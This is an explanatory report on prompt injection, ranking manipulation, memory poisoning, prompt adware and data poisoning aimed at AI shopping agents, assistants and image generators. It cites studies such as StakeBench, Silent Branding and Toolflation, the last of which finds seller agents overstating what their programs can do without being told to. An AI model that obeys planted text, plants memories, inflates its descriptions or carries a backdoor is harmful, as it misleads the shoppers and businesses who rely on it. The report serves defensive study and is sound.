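An attacker who cannot see how the checker processes a page has good reason to repeat the message in so many forms, because only one copy has to get through. Most of the attacks Unit 42 found on the web used simple persuasion, the same false claims of authority that people type into chatbots.

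Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the scam page succeeded against a deployed advert checker. Many retellings say the page fooled one, and Unit 42's own heading calls it a "bypass", but the text under that heading says only that the attackers designed the page to bypass review. The page therefore shows that scammers consider AI advert review worth attacking, but not how often those attacks succeed.

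Unit 42 also sorts attacks on a four-level severity scale.

| Severity | What the attacker wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | To disrupt or waste a model's output without lasting harm | Irrelevant answers, text that keeps automated readers away |
| Medium | To bias a judgement that does not involve money | Only favourable reviews of a business, a high rating for a job applicant |
| High | To make money or spread harmful content | Approval of a scam advert, promotion of a phishing site, an unauthorised payment |
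| Critical | To damage systems or expose confidential data | A deleted database, a leaked contact list or system prompt |

Unit 42 assigns these levels by the attacker's intent because it has little information about which attacks work. The scam page falls under "high" whether or not it fooled anyone. A marketer might order the levels differently, because a leaked system prompt, which counts as critical here, may harm a company's customers less than an advert that defrauds them.

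An attack does not need hidden text or explicit commands. Unit 42 found a page that imitated a betting company and used its visible footer to present itself as the only trusted source. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases by defining planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, an advertiser has the authority to describe its product, but not to decide whether its advert passes review.

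### StakeBench: 3,168 attacks on shopping agents

StakeBench is a controlled test of how planted reviews can affect a purchase. Wang and colleagues ran it in a working imitation of an online shop, with no real customers or money. They wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, from groceries to electronics, making 264 cases. Of these, 156 were indirect attacks. In the other 108, included for comparison, the attacker could write directly into the agent's instructions.

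Under the threat model for the indirect attacks, the attacker could change only reviews, ratings and product information, which an ordinary reviewer or seller might control. The attacker could not change the site's code, the system prompt or the agent. This makes the results more relevant to real shops than tests in which the attacker can rewrite any part of a page.

The researchers tested two agents that anyone can install. NanoBrowser is a browser extension that separates planning from navigation, while BrowserUse handles both in a single loop. The researchers ran each agent with OpenAI's GPT-5 and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave four combinations. They ran every case three times on each combination, for a total of 3,168 attacked runs.

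An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action, such as completing the wrong purchase, and not if it merely announced it. GPT-5 judged the results, although it was one of the tested models. Human reviewers checked half of the runs and agreed with its verdicts on attack success about 91% of the time.

| Agent and model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that disrupted the shopper's task | Direct attacks that succeeded |
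|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 79.01% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 85.80% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 92.28% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 76.85% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate of indirect attacks, measured as a share of attacked runs, by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser but by less than one point on BrowserUse. A shop or software company therefore can't infer an agent's robustness from a test of its model alone.

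Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents do not reliably resist any type of attack across these combinations. With GPT-5, however, neither agent obeyed a planted request to publish the shopper's personal details in any of the 72 runs across the two. With Gemini, the same attack succeeded in 44% of runs on NanoBrowser and 28% on BrowserUse.

The pretext also affected how often attacks succeeded. Against BrowserUse with GPT-5, one attack on order details, including the delivery address, succeeded in 3% of runs. An attack on the delivery address that used a different pretext succeeded in 89%. Each figure is based on only 36 runs, but the gap is far too large to dismiss as chance.

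### Who bears the harm

StakeBench classifies attacks by the party they harm. Attacks on users (shoppers) publish private data, cause unwanted purchases or alter orders. Attacks on sellers bias assessments of their products, lower their ratings, cancel their sales or create duplicate orders. Attacks on the platform (the marketplace) imitate official notices, get agents to act without permission, bypass normal procedures or trap agents in loops.

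| Party harmed | Successful attacks, NanoBrowser | Successful attacks, BrowserUse | Disrupted tasks, NanoBrowser | Disrupted tasks, BrowserUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 49.54% | 50.46% | 18.52% | 18.75% |
| Seller | 59.95% | 56.71% | 34.95% | 38.66% |
| Platform | 48.21% | 46.13% | 34.57% | 35.42% |

These groups overlap, so their totals cannot be added. If an agent obeys a fake marketplace notice and publishes a shopper's address, the shopper loses privacy and the marketplace's genuine notices lose value. Wang and colleagues count that run under both user and platform harm. By design, every indirect attack on a user or seller also involves at least one kind of platform harm, and only the loop attack targets the platform alone. Some classifications are debatable. For example, duplicate orders count as harm to the seller, although the shopper may pay for the extra items.

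The division helps because these parties control different defences. The marketplace can moderate reviews, and the shopper can require a confirmation before payment. A displaced seller can do neither and may not know that an attack happened.

### Why a completed task can hide an attack

For each indirect attack, Wang and colleagues recorded whether the attacker succeeded and whether the agent still completed the shopper's task. This gives four possible outcomes, illustrated here with the purchase of a kettle.

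| | Shopper's task completed | Shopper's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | Robust behaviour: the agent buys the kettle and ignores the planted review. | Misaligned disruption: the agent abandons the purchase but does nothing else the attacker wanted. |
| Attack succeeds | Stealthy parasitism: the agent buys the kettle but also publishes the shopper's address. | Compounded failure: the agent places three separate orders instead of one. |

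They also recorded erratic behaviour, such as repeated loops, which could accompany any of these outcomes.

Stealthy parasitism is the hardest outcome to detect. Suppose a shopper asks for a pair of headphones and lets the agent choose another pair if the reviews recommend one. A planted review promotes a rival pair, and the agent buys that instead. The shopper receives working headphones and a correct receipt. The marketplace records a normal search, product page visit and payment, and the seller of the original pair sees only one fewer sale. Detecting the attack requires knowing what the agent would have bought without the planted review. A shopper who buys once has no way to compare, but a tester can run the task with and without the review.

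Two StakeBench attacks tried to substitute a product in roughly this way. With GPT-5, they succeeded in 83–100% of runs and disrupted the shopper's task in no more than 3%. A company that monitored only failed purchases would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks.

A task can also be marked "completed" even though it causes harm later. In one attack on order details, NanoBrowser with Gemini followed the planted instruction in 83% of runs, yet the judge recorded no disrupted tasks. The agent had finished its purchases, even though a customer's parcel could have gone to a stranger.

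Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often when they blended in with what the shopper was trying to do. When the promoted product belonged to the category the shopper wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. For a product from another category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the attack succeeded in only 6% of runs on BrowserUse but 28% on NanoBrowser.

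Substituting a product is easier when the shopper gives the agent more freedom. In one test, an attack succeeded in 78% of runs with the full request, 66% without the permission to pay, and 61% without the description of a hurried shopper. A fair objection to StakeBench is that an agent told to follow the reviews is partly obeying the shopper when it buys what a review recommends, and a person with the same instructions might also fall for a convincing fake. Wang and colleagues reply that real shoppers delegate in this way, so attackers can exploit that freedom. That justifies counting the harm, but the success rate for substituted products partly reflects trust in reviews, not only confusion about whose orders to follow.

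Zhang and colleagues at Amazon found that defences are also weak against attacks that stay inside the user's task. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time when a rule restricted which tools an agent could use, compared with 17.0% with no defence. The attacks generally used the tools that the task required and changed only the values passing through them. When software detected and removed suspicious text, attempts to change the agent's objective succeeded 2.4% of the time, but attacks that falsified what the agent observed succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those that falsified its record of the current state succeeded 12.1% of the time.

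### Failures before and after the planted text

A low success rate can mean that an agent resists an attack, or that it never reaches the planted text. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues started BrowserUse at different points in the same substitution task. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page, and in 97.2% when it started at the planted instruction. The researchers attribute the difference to runs in which the agent went wrong earlier in the task.

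They infer that their figures may underestimate the danger to more capable agents, which will get lost less often. That would follow if newer models were no better at resisting the text once they reached it, but results from 2026 suggest that some are much better.

Another experiment tested whether a contradictory star rating would weaken an attack. The researchers paired a hostile review, written to make the agent cancel a purchase, with either a low rating that matched it or a high one that contradicted it. The contradiction reduced the attack's success rate from 56% to 19% with GPT-5, but left it at 86% with Gemini. Even the reduction with GPT-5 offers little lasting protection, because an attacker who writes a review also chooses its rating and can make the two match.

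### A product image that changed the choice

In a small additional test, Wang and colleagues changed only a product image. They asked BrowserUse with GPT-5 to choose the best of three Diet Pepsi packs, and ran each condition 30 times. With the original image, the agent chose the 15-can pack in 10% of runs and the 12-can pack in 70%. After the researchers added false bestseller badges and other promotional claims to the 15-can pack's image, the agent chose that pack in 76.67% of runs and the 12-can pack in 20%.

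In another condition, the researchers kept the altered image but gave the 15-can pack a low rating, and the agent still chose that pack in 23.33% of runs. The researchers did not report results for the same ratings with the original image, so the badges' contribution to that figure is unknown.

The experiment shows that an image alone can influence a shopping agent, but it covers one type of product, one agent, one model and one kind of alteration. The false badges also functioned as misleading advertising and contained no hidden command, so a filter that searches only for instructions might miss them. A marketplace could detect a false bestseller badge more reliably by checking it against its own sales records.

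### Results from newer models

Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several of the latest figures are far lower than StakeBench's, but they come from different tests, so they don't show precisely how much StakeBench's rates would change.

The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In the system card, its report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic says that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other area in its tests of agents. But the browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, and a shop that uses the same model in another agent may not get the same protection.

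*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes a scenario closer to selling. The model played a merchant in a game, and an attacker planted text with false authority to make it quote a price of zero. The attack succeeded in none of 15 runs with Claude Opus, 3 of 15 with GPT-5.4 and 9 of 15 with Gemini. In another scenario, an attacker used text in an invoice to try to trigger an enormous restocking order, and failed in all 45 runs. Fifteen runs per model are too few for a precise rate, but the merchant results suggest that a newer model does not guarantee protection.

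Even a strong model can fail in a particular product. The security vendor Reco put a false internal note in a lead record and gave the record to an Agentforce agent running Claude Fable 5. The agent searched for another company's sales opportunities, which had nothing to do with the employee's request, even though its system prompt included an explicit instruction to treat such records as data and never follow instructions in them. Reco sells protection against such failures, and a single example doesn't show how often they happen. The search itself sent no data outside the company, so the potential damage would depend on what else the agent could do.

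## Steering which brands an assistant recommends

A marketer can also attack another company's assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, to make it recommend one brand more often. Unlike hijacking a shopping agent, this attack doesn't need to make the assistant buy anything, because the user reads the biased answer and then makes the purchase.

The marketer could gain new customers. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), a study based on data from the measurement company Scrunch AI, found that assistants' recommendations mainly affected people who had shown no recent interest in the brand. Scrunch sells such measurements, so it benefits if marketers consider them important.

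Assistants favour some brands even without an attack. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each recommended their top choice in 70–76% of responses, averaged across topics. For electric cars, all three chose Tesla about 90% of the time, which puts an unfamiliar manufacturer at a large disadvantage. Because of these preferences, a recommendation rate under attack is hard to interpret without the rate before the attack.

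### From clear product pages to planted memories

Suppose a small company makes tents and wants assistants to recommend them. Its options range from ordinary marketing to attacks:

| What the company does | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the product clearly | States the tent's weight, price and waterproof rating | People and assistants get accurate facts |
| Writes to suit models | Adds a heading that matches a common question about camping in heavy rain | Assistants find the page relevant and quote it |
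| Makes false claims | Invents an award or a bestseller ranking | Assistants have a false reason to prefer the tent |
| Plants a command | Hides text telling assistants to mention no other tent | The command overrides the user's request for a fair comparison |
| Plants a memory | Gets an assistant to store the company as a trusted source | Later answers favour the company, even if the assistant never reads its website again |

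Writing to suit models is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation (SEO), the older practice of getting pages to rank higher in search results. Some researchers also use "GEO" for the more deceptive methods.

Matching the user's words can make a deceptive method more effective too. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) planted text promoting an invented camera. The assistant mentioned only that camera in 36% of answers when the text closely echoed the user's request, and in 0–9% otherwise.

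### Where legitimate optimisation ends

Search marketers already work under rules about what counts as fair. According to Nestaas and colleagues, search engines recommend descriptive web addresses and written descriptions of images, but prohibit stuffing pages with keywords or building networks of artificial links. Hidden commands also have a precedent. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that white text on a white background was an SEO trick 25 years ago.

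According to Microsoft, some sellers of marketing tools advertise code that plants memories in AI assistants, calling it an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Microsoft's security researchers call the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compare it to adware.

Security researchers also differ in how they classify this kind of manipulation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) treats a command in a product review as an attack even when the application can only summarise reviews. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, call their method of manipulating rankings a "more benign application" of adversarial attacks, although it can put an expensive coffee machine at the top of the list for someone who asked for a cheap one.

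*GEO-Bench* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a description is meant to influence an AI ranking system or to inform a human reader. Under this test, exaggerated claims that do not help a buyer count as manipulation. But purpose alone is a poor way to identify manipulation, because a tent company might write an excellent guide to waterproofing solely to get assistants to cite it, and campers would still benefit. Nestaas and colleagues consider the boundary unclear because traditional SEO encourages pages that match what people search for. A platform that wants to penalise a persuasive page may therefore have to determine whether its claims are true.

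Two useful tests of a tactic are whether its claims are true and whether the company has authority over what it is trying to influence. Zhang and colleagues base their definition of an attack on authority. The tent company can describe its tent, but it has no authority to decide which rivals an assistant mentions or which sources a user trusts. Accurate pages written to suit models pass both tests, but hidden commands and planted memories fail the second even if every factual claim in them is true.

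### How ranking attacks work

In a ranking attack, a seller changes its text so that a model ranks its product above those of other sellers. Retrieval first selects a set of listings or pages, often about ten, and the model then puts them in order. *SCI-Defense* (2026) assumes that the seller can rewrite only its own listing but can test versions on a ranking model. The attack succeeds if the product reaches the top few places.

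Much of the later research builds on studies from 2024. Kumar and Lakkaraju altered product text for a model whose weights they had, and Nestaas and colleagues attacked live products. *Sales Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024) altered the user's question instead of the product text.

| Study | Model | Outcome | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju | Llama-2 | Ranks a $199 coffee machine first | Almost never | In most runs |
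| Nestaas and colleagues | Bing Copilot | Recommends an invented camera | 34.0% | 59.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemma | Mentions the brand Instant Pot | 0% with one wording of the question | 100% with another |

Kumar and Lakkaraju gave Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They added a string of tokens, *s*, to the entry for the $199 ColdBrew Master. A program then searched for the string that minimised this quantity:

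−log *p*("1. ColdBrew Master" | prompt containing *s*)

The program searched for tokens that would make the model more likely to begin its list with the ColdBrew Master machine. It started with placeholder tokens. At each step, it used the model's weights to find promising substitutions and changed one token. ColdBrew Master reached first place within 100 steps.

The resulting string was gibberish, and it worked best when the products stayed in the same order in the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs. For another machine, which cost $89 and usually came second, the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it when the list was shuffled. Shuffling the list during the search as well produced strings that worked much better when the order changed. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) made readability part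 of the search, so that the added text could pass for product copy.

Nestaas and colleagues influenced Copilot's recommendations without access to model weights. They put pages for invented products on their own website and hid commands in the pages in tiny white text. The hidden command let an unknown camera compete with cameras from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, which Copilot recommended 57.9% of the time. However, the researchers named their website in the test requests because its pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find them. A real seller would first have to get its pages into the top search results.

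The researchers also tested whether the method worked when the question did not name a website. They planted a note on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well, claiming that GitHub was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search engine, repeated the claim in answer to a general question. A page could also promote a different page. This succeeded at most 25% of the time on Bing, but in 80% of the successes the answer did not mention the page containing the command. A seller could use such a page to promote its products and plausibly deny responsibility.

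Chatbots and prompt-writing services often suggest questions for users to ask, and whoever writes a suggestion can choose wording that favours a brand. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing words in 449 shopping questions with synonyms, such as "superior" for "ultimate", and collecting 1,000 answers to each version from each of four open models. The largest increase in how often a model mentioned the chosen brand was 78.3 percentage points. The average increase was only 0.14 to 1.10 points, measured over the first 64 tokens of each answer. However, an attacker can test many questions and publish only the most effective one.

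An assistant can mention a brand without recommending it. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, Gemma's answer named Netflix but criticized its selection of films. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) therefore scores mentions and recommendations separately, and counts a recommendation only if the answer presents the brand as something the user could choose. Studies that count every mention may overstate the commercial value of an attack.

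### Experiments in an agent marketplace

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which assistants buy from agents that represent restaurants and building contractors. The researchers gave some businesses honest descriptions and others false credentials, false claims of popularity, alarming claims about rivals or one of two prompt injections. They counted how many of three possible payments each manipulative business received.

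GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged less than one payment to the manipulative business. Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the methods, while Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and injections often redirected all their payments to the attacker. False claims about credentials and popularity also worked on the two open models. These results measure payments rather than recommendation rates, so they cannot be compared directly with those from 2024.

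Replying first gave businesses a larger advantage than any of these manipulations. Assistants accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and market. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but when choosing contractors it still picked the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. A business might therefore gain more from a faster reply than from a dishonest description. A marketplace could remove that advantage by presenting all offers together.

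Later work has concentrated on manipulation that contains no commands, so filters that look for commands miss it. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how claims about a product's popularity can change how often a system shows it. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) considers reviews that repeat praise without any facts about the product. A hundred such reviews give a shopper little more information than one, but the repetition can still change the ranking.

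### When every seller does the same

An attack that helps one seller can fail when its rivals copy it. Nestaas and colleagues asked assistants to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the sellers attacked. Let *r*(attack, *k*) be a seller's recommendation rate if it attacks while *k* of its three rivals also attack, and *r*(honest, *k*) its rate if it does not. The experiment found the pattern known as a prisoner's dilemma:

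- *r*(attack, *k*) > *r*(honest, *k*) for every *k* from 0 to 3, so each seller gains by attacking whatever the others do.
- *r*(attack, 3) < *r*(honest, 0), so all four do worse when everyone attacks than when nobody does.

When several sellers attack an assistant at once, they can all lose because it may recommend nothing. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to make any recommendation in this situation.

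Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, tested a market in which the buyer must choose something. They used real programs, ten that collect data from Amazon and ten from Instagram. Before the market opened, they ran every program to find out which of 360 questions it could answer, such as what a product's bestseller rank is. Each program had a seller agent, which wrote the program's description using a real sample of its output, its rivals' descriptions and data on how often buyers had chosen each program. The agent was instructed only to get its program chosen more often.

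The sellers could rewrite their descriptions 19 times. Two programming agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as buyers and chose programs from the descriptions alone. All five seller models eventually wrote descriptions that overstated what the programs could do. The next table shows how often, on average, the two buyers chose the most capable program at the end.

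| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon programs | Instagram programs |
|---|---|---|
| The original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

The averages can hide large differences between buyers. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, Claude Code chose the best program 90% of the time and Codex only 8%.

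Buyers did not necessarily do worse when the best program lost share. With four of the seller models, the lost choices went to other capable programs, and buyers' success never ended more than seven points below its starting level. With Gemini as the seller model, about half of what a description claimed was missing from the sample output its seller had seen. These sellers also copied successful rivals until the descriptions were nearly identical, and buyers then mostly chose whichever program came first in a randomly ordered list. Buyers' success fell from about 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have achieved 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

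Some sellers gained from this collapse. Programs that could answer almost nothing attracted no buyers at first but ended up with a quarter to two fifths of the choices. A dishonest seller with a poor product may therefore have no reason to want a truce, which makes voluntary restraint harder to maintain than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

Nobody had told Gemini to deceive buyers, so a company that lets an agent write its listings could publish false claims without intending to. The sellers exaggerated only mildly when given one added sentence telling them to claim only what their programs returned. Consumer markets may be less fragile than this one, because Tang and colleagues fixed prices and hid brand names, so buyers had only the descriptions to judge by.

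### Memory poisoning through "Summarize with AI" buttons

A company can avoid competing for a place in each answer if it gets into the assistant's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft described how companies try to do this:

1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on an article. The button is a link to an assistant's website, and the link's address contains a prompt.
2. A reader clicks it. The assistant opens with the prompt already filled in, and may run it immediately.
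3. The prompt asks for a summary, which the reader wanted. It also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant complies, it saves this alongside the user's real preferences.
5. Weeks later, the user asks for advice on a purchase. The assistant's software adds the saved memory to the prompt, and the answer may favour the company.

The prompt arrives as if the user had written it, so training a model to distrust web pages may not help. A user who sees a useful summary also has little reason to suspect that the click did anything else.

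Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were written to store an entire sales pitch there. Ready-made tools made this easy. A free code package called CiteMET generates the buttons, and website plugins do the same.

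These figures count attempts and do not measure how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instructions or how many later answers changed. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on the advice of a poisoned assistant is hypothetical. The email sample is also weak evidence of how many companies use such buttons across the web.

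Retellings have overstated the evidence. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* classifies the findings as actual harm, as did the OECD's entry on Capsule's research. The AI-generated summary in the Microsoft entry also gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently confusing companies with prompts.

Once stored, a planted preference can lead an assistant to mislead users by omission. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested planted preferences in scenarios about decisions such as health and money, though not about brands. Where the right choice depended on the user's values, two models never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when their memory was neutral, but did so in 80–95% of answers after a preference was planted. A stored preference for short answers, for example, might make an assistant leave out a warning about a product's drawbacks.

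An attacker may be able to influence an assistant's recommendations without using a button. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a firm as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the firm.

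Forcepoint's story describes a threat model, and TechRadar's figures for an attack called MINJA come from research conditions. MINJA used ordinary queries to plant records in an agent's memory. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, it planted them more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's wider goal more than 70% of the time. According to a later paper, these conditions were idealised, so the rates may not apply to a commercial assistant.

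### Prompt adware

Promotional instructions can also enter through files that a user installs. In November 2026, the security company Check Point reported on Haiou, a package that people use to jailbreak OpenAI's programming agent Codex. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) explains that Haiou also changes the standing instructions that Codex reads in every session. When the user types an ordinary greeting, Codex responds with an advert for a third-party AI gateway, a service that forwards users' requests to models.

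Check Point calls this "prompt adware". Haiou adds sentences to a configuration file rather than running a program that displays adverts, as conventional adware does, so a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss it. The added instructions also have more authority than text on a web page, because the agent's software treats that file as trusted.

Haiou's developer apparently tried the same approach on Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which recognised the injection and refused to follow it in Check Point's tests. Check Point found no sign that Haiou stole data or that the gateway was malicious. Drimel warns that the same method could bias an agent's recommendations, which would be harder to notice than an advert after a greeting, but Haiou was not found to do this.

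A marketing team could face this risk when it installs free instructions for writing adverts or choosing software. The team would need to read the instructions before installing them and check them later for changes. Promotional content trained into a model would be harder to find, because it leaves no readable file.

### Platform policies and enforcement

Microsoft's published response to memory poisoning is mainly technical. Copilot filters known injection patterns, tries to separate users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. Microsoft removed the companies' names from the prompts it published and reported no penalties against them. It also published searches that corporate customers can use to find suspicious links in their email and see who clicked them, but these work only in Microsoft's security products.

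Forcepoint proposes that assistants record where each memory came from and whether the user confirmed it. Phrases meant to control future behaviour, or the sudden appearance of an unfamiliar vendor, would raise a memory's risk score. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the assistant would ask the user before saving it. These checks could catch a memory that suddenly names an unfamiliar tent company as a trusted source. They would be less effective when the user has already bought from the company and the planted memory looks like a genuine preference.

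Marketplaces can do more about rankings because they see every competing listing. SCI-Defense proposes that the platform look for signs of manipulation and demote suspicious listings. ANTIDOTE groups reviews that make the same factual claim, which limits what a seller can gain from repetition without requiring anyone to decide which reviews are malicious. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace display its own records of what each program outputs beside the seller's description. A shop could similarly show return rates, which a seller can't change by rewriting a listing.

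## Attacks on image generators and training data

An outsider can attack an image generator by typing a prompt or by tampering with its training data. Both methods also work on text models.

### Where filters sit and how they fail

Suppose a soft-drink brand lets fans place its mascot in any scene they describe. Fans can post the results, so the brand wants to block violent, sexual and hateful pictures. It can filter at three points.

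A prompt filter checks the fan's text and any uploaded photo before the model runs. It fails when harmless words produce a harmful picture. For example, a request for the mascot lying on a kitchen floor in a pool of strawberry sauce contains no violent words, but the result may look like a murder scene. Disguised wording and gradual escalation, which also work on chatbots, can get past the filter too.

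Other controls work during generation. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. A developer can train the model to avoid certain subjects, steer it away from them at each step, or stop generation when a half-finished picture looks suspicious. But the pictures at early steps are too blurred to judge well, and a model can sometimes combine permitted elements into a forbidden scene. Anyone who has the model's weights can also turn these controls off.

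A filter on the finished image checks what the fan would see, so it may catch the strawberry sauce. However, it recognises only the kinds of content its developer prepared it for, and a strict setting will also reject harmless pictures of spilled sauce. It also cannot detect facts outside the picture, such as whether a real person agreed to appear in it.

### The Grok image scandal

Users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter other people's photos, and the central problem was the lack of consent. Grok's image generator launched in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 December, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, Newswav reports. Users asked Grok to put women and children in bikinis and sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly.

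The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images made by Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. According to The Decoder, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised images of men, women or children, which implies about three million in total.

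In 101 of the sampled images, the sexualised person was probably a child, which implies about 23,000 such images in total. Vergnolle (2026) presents this estimate as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writing that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Sampling error alone would allow roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Most users apparently needed no special technique. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok typically refused to generate nudity but did generate images of people in revealing clothes. A nudity filter would pass a picture of a woman in a bikini, and the picture would be unobjectionable if she had consented to it. Nobody has published how many requests Grok refused, so these counts do not give an attack success rate.

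X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and later blocked all altered images of real people in revealing clothing. X can apply the later rule without knowing whether the person pictured consented. A brand whose campaign accepts uploaded photos could adopt the same rule or refuse photos of people.

An EU ban on "nudification" began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), it covers AI-generated sexual or intimate images of people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before offering a system in the EU. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35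 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that the ban applies to putting a system into service as well as selling it. A brand that builds a supplier's image generator into its own app should therefore check the supplier's safeguards.

Enforcement has barely begun. The day after the ban took effect, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.

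### How data poisoning works

When only a brand's own designers use an image generator, strangers cannot type requests into it. They may still have supplied some of its training data. Data poisoning works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a behaviour, such as drawing a certain logo, and perhaps a trigger, a word or phrase that will set it off.
2. The attacker makes examples of that behaviour. For an image generator, an example is a picture with a caption. For a chatbot, it may be a web page, or a question with an answer.
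3. The attacker gets the examples into data that a developer will use, for instance by sharing a dataset, publishing web pages or taking a job writing training examples.
4. The developer trains a model on the data. Each example changes the weights slightly, so the model becomes more likely to produce similar output.
5. The trained model shows the behaviour when a prompt contains the trigger. If the attack has no trigger, the behaviour appears in some of the model's ordinary output.

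A backdoor is hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger. Tests before release can easily miss one because testers don't know which trigger to try.

An attacker can target pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, or fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. A marketing team is far more likely to fine-tune a model than to pretrain one, perhaps to teach an image generator its house style.

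### The Silent Branding Attack

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made image generators add logos that nobody had requested. In a simpler first experiment, they fine-tuned SDXL, an open image generator, on pictures of a toy in various places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. The model then added the toy to unrelated scenes, such as a campfire.

The way these models learn helps to explain this. During training, software adds random noise ε to a picture, and the model tries to predict that noise. Training minimises the average of

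‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where z_t is the noisy picture at step t, c is the caption in numerical form, and ε_θ is the model's prediction. If a toy appears in most of the pictures and no caption accounts for it, the model can reduce its error by expecting the toy everywhere.

A logo pasted at random would work too, but people would notice it. Jang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that hides the logo in four stages:

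1. It fine-tunes a copy of SDXL on pictures of the logo, so that the copy can draw it.
2. It adds a little noise to a target picture and has the copy redraw it with a logo, repeating this until the logo emerges somewhere. This finds a spot where the logo looks natural.
3. It goes back to the original picture and repaints only that spot, matching the picture's style.
4. It enlarges the spot and sharpens the logo's details.

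The captions stay the same. On one tarot card, the program worked the Nvidia logo into a crown.

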